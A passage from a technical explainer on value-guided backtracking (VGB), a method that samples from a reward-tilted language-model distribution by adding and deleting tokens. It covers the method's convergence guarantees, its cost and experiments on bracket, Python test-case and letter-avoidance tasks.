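- Deleting the last token has weight $\hat V(x, y_{1:h})$.

The walk stays where it is half the time, a technical device that guarantees convergence. Otherwise, it picks a move with probability proportional to its weight. The empty response has nothing to delete, and a complete response allows only deletion. If we write $\bar V$ for the average of $\hat V$ one token later, over the base model's choices, the probability of deletion when the walk moves is

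$$\frac{\hat V(x, y_{1:h})}{\hat V(x, y_{1:h}) + \bar V(x, y_{1:h})}.$$

With exact values, the two terms are equal and the walk is as likely to delete as to add. If the later values are lower than the current one, the prefix looked better than it was, and the walk is more likely to delete.

### Repairing a value that comes one token late

In the earlier delayed-value example, each score comes one token late, so stepwise sampling adds 0s and 1s with equal probability. VGB does the same, except at the last position, where it uses the true reward. But once a bit is written, the scores of the next candidates reflect it. Their average is 1.46 times the current score if the last bit was 1, and 0.54 times if it was 0. VGB therefore tends to keep the 1s, deleting a 1 with probability 0.41 and a 0 with probability 0.65.

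To check that this gives exactly the right proportions, we assign each link between a prefix and its one-token extension the weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:h} \mid x)\, \hat V(x, y_{1:h})$, where $y_{1:h}$ is the extension. From any prefix, the walk then follows each link with probability proportional to its weight. In the long run, such a walk spends time at each prefix in proportion to the total weight of that prefix's links.

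A complete response has only one link. If its final value is the true $e^{r/\beta}$, the weight of that link is

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is proportional to the tilted distribution. Errors in the values of unfinished prefixes don't affect these proportions. They only affect how quickly the walk settles down and how often it reaches a complete response. This is also why VGB needs the true final reward. If it has only an estimate for complete responses, it reproduces the errors in that estimate.

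### The cost of a guarantee

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within a constant factor of the truth and the true final reward is available, VGB comes as close to the tilted distribution as desired after on the order of $H^2$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Running more steps reduces the error further without the better estimates that stepwise sampling would need. The proof generalizes a 1989 result by Sinclair and Jerrum, who used a similar walk to turn approximate counts of a problem's solutions into nearly uniform random solutions.

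The $H^2$ arises because a walk that adds and deletes tokens with equal probability takes about $H^2$ moves to get from 0 to $H$ tokens, or about 160,000 moves for a 400-token response.

The walk usually stops at an unfinished prefix. With exact values, it spends only a fraction $1/(2H)$ of its time at complete responses, so the program has to repeat the run about $H$ times. This takes a total of order $H^3$ steps, or 64 million for 400 tokens before constant factors, compared with 400 for stepwise sampling. Making the walk pause longer at complete responses reduces the total to order $H^2$. Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that methods of this kind can't do much better.

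Their second theorem requires only that the average ratios in $\chi^2_h$ are bounded, and doesn't need the true final reward. Its guarantee is much weaker, since the number of steps grows as $H^5$ and the output only has to cover the tilted distribution, without matching its proportions. For 400 tokens and average ratios of at most 1.1, the theorem guarantees that responses making up 90% of the tilted distribution are each at most about 230,000 times rarer in VGB's output than in the tilted distribution. A developer who can check answers can make up for this by drawing enough samples and keeping a correct one, but that might take hundreds of thousands of runs.

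Golowich and colleagues point out that SMC achieves closeness in total variation, which is stronger than coverage, under a similar average-case condition. But their theorem assumes that the true final reward is known and token-level coverage is bounded, so it doesn't replace the coverage result when the final reward is unknown.

Golowich and colleagues show that the prefixes VGB visits have the same distribution as those in a version of SMC where each particle has a random number of children, independently of the others. VGB explores one branch at a time, while this version of SMC grows all branches together. With exact values, each particle has one child on average, and a single starting particle has only a $1/(H+1)$ chance of producing any complete response of $H$ tokens. For 400 tokens, that chance is one in 401, which also shows why both methods need so much computation.

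### Small synthetic tests

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped VGB as soon as it completed a response. Stopping this early saves time but can bias the output when the values are wrong, and the theorems don't cover it.

VGB is the backtracking method that came closer to the target than stepwise sampling on the A, B, C task. For responses of 5 to 10 tokens, the number of steps it took grew roughly as the square of the length. When the values were trained on little data, the number could grow considerably faster.

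VGB's advantage was clearest on the parity task, where stepwise sampling with a partly trained value network has to guess a bit in every block. VGB makes the same guesses, but every continuation of a wrong guess has a value close to zero, so VGB almost always deletes the guess and tries again. With responses of 32 to 50 bits, VGB found a correct response in less time than stepwise sampling at most stages of training, despite its extra moves. Its lead grew with the number of blocks.

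### Brackets and Python tests

The next experiment used a small language model trained to write 32 correctly nested brackets, most of them square. Rohatgi and colleagues gave it an unusual beginning of 16 round brackets, from which it rarely finished correctly, and trained a value network on its completions. The table shows results for 3,000 completions per method. No method had access to the true reward. A step is one move for VGB and one generated token for the other methods.

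| Method | Steps | Correct | Different correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Stepwise sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Blockwise best-of-8, one-token blocks | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Blockwise best-of-32, eight-token blocks | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| Blockwise sampling from 32, four-token blocks | 544 | 64.5% | 140 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

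Blockwise best-of-8 was slightly more accurate than VGB but produced far fewer distinct completions. Blockwise sampling was as varied as VGB but much less accurate. The momentum version makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, which cut the number of steps by a factor of five. These results come from a single beginning, so they may not hold for others.

A second test used 12 beginnings and gave the methods the true final reward. Rohatgi and colleagues compared where opening brackets appeared in each method's output and in correct completions by the base model. VGB had a smaller error than stepwise sampling on all 12, averaging 0.25 compared with 0.39. The momentum version was faster than VGB but did only about as well as stepwise sampling, so it lost VGB's more accurate distribution.

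VGB took modestly fewer steps than whole-response rejection sampling, which draws complete responses until one is correct. VGB averaged 416 steps, compared with 604 for rejection sampling, but rejection sampling has no distributional error. VGB was slower on two of the 12 beginnings. Its advantage should grow when correct responses are rarer, but these 17-token completions are too short to show by how much.

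The Python experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B to write test cases for a function that appends an item to a list. VGB and stepwise sampling both had access to the true reward, and Rohatgi and colleagues compared 1,000 valid test cases from each with valid ones from the base model. VGB matched the base model's list lengths better, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2 for stepwise sampling, a gap of about two standard errors. The share of distinct test cases was almost the same, at 37.4% and 37.0%. Stepwise sampling matched the mix of object types slightly better, but the difference was within the standard error.

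In this task, VGB produced more valid test cases than stepwise sampling when the value network used an average of the language model's internal states over all the tokens written so far. VGB had no advantage when the network used only the state at the last token.

### Backtracking from a mask

VGB can also improve on a mask without any trained values. Rohatgi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B for a 32-token sentence without the letter "e", which it managed in only 6 of 10,000 unguided attempts. They set the value of an allowed prefix to $\alpha^{H-h}$, where $\alpha$ is a rough guess at the chance of avoiding the letter in one more token. If the allowed next tokens have total probability $m$ under the base model, VGB deletes the last token with probability

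$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + m}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.3$, this is 25% when $m$ is 0.9 and 86% when $m$ is 0.05. VGB therefore tends to backtrack where a mask would force an unlikely word, which is where the mask's bias comes from.

For every $\alpha$ tested from 0.1 to 0.5, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from masked sampling, and a larger Qwen model assigned them higher probabilities. Masked sampling can also take many steps, because it can reach a point where almost every likely token contains an "e". In a 16-token version of the task, one masked response took 148,251 steps.
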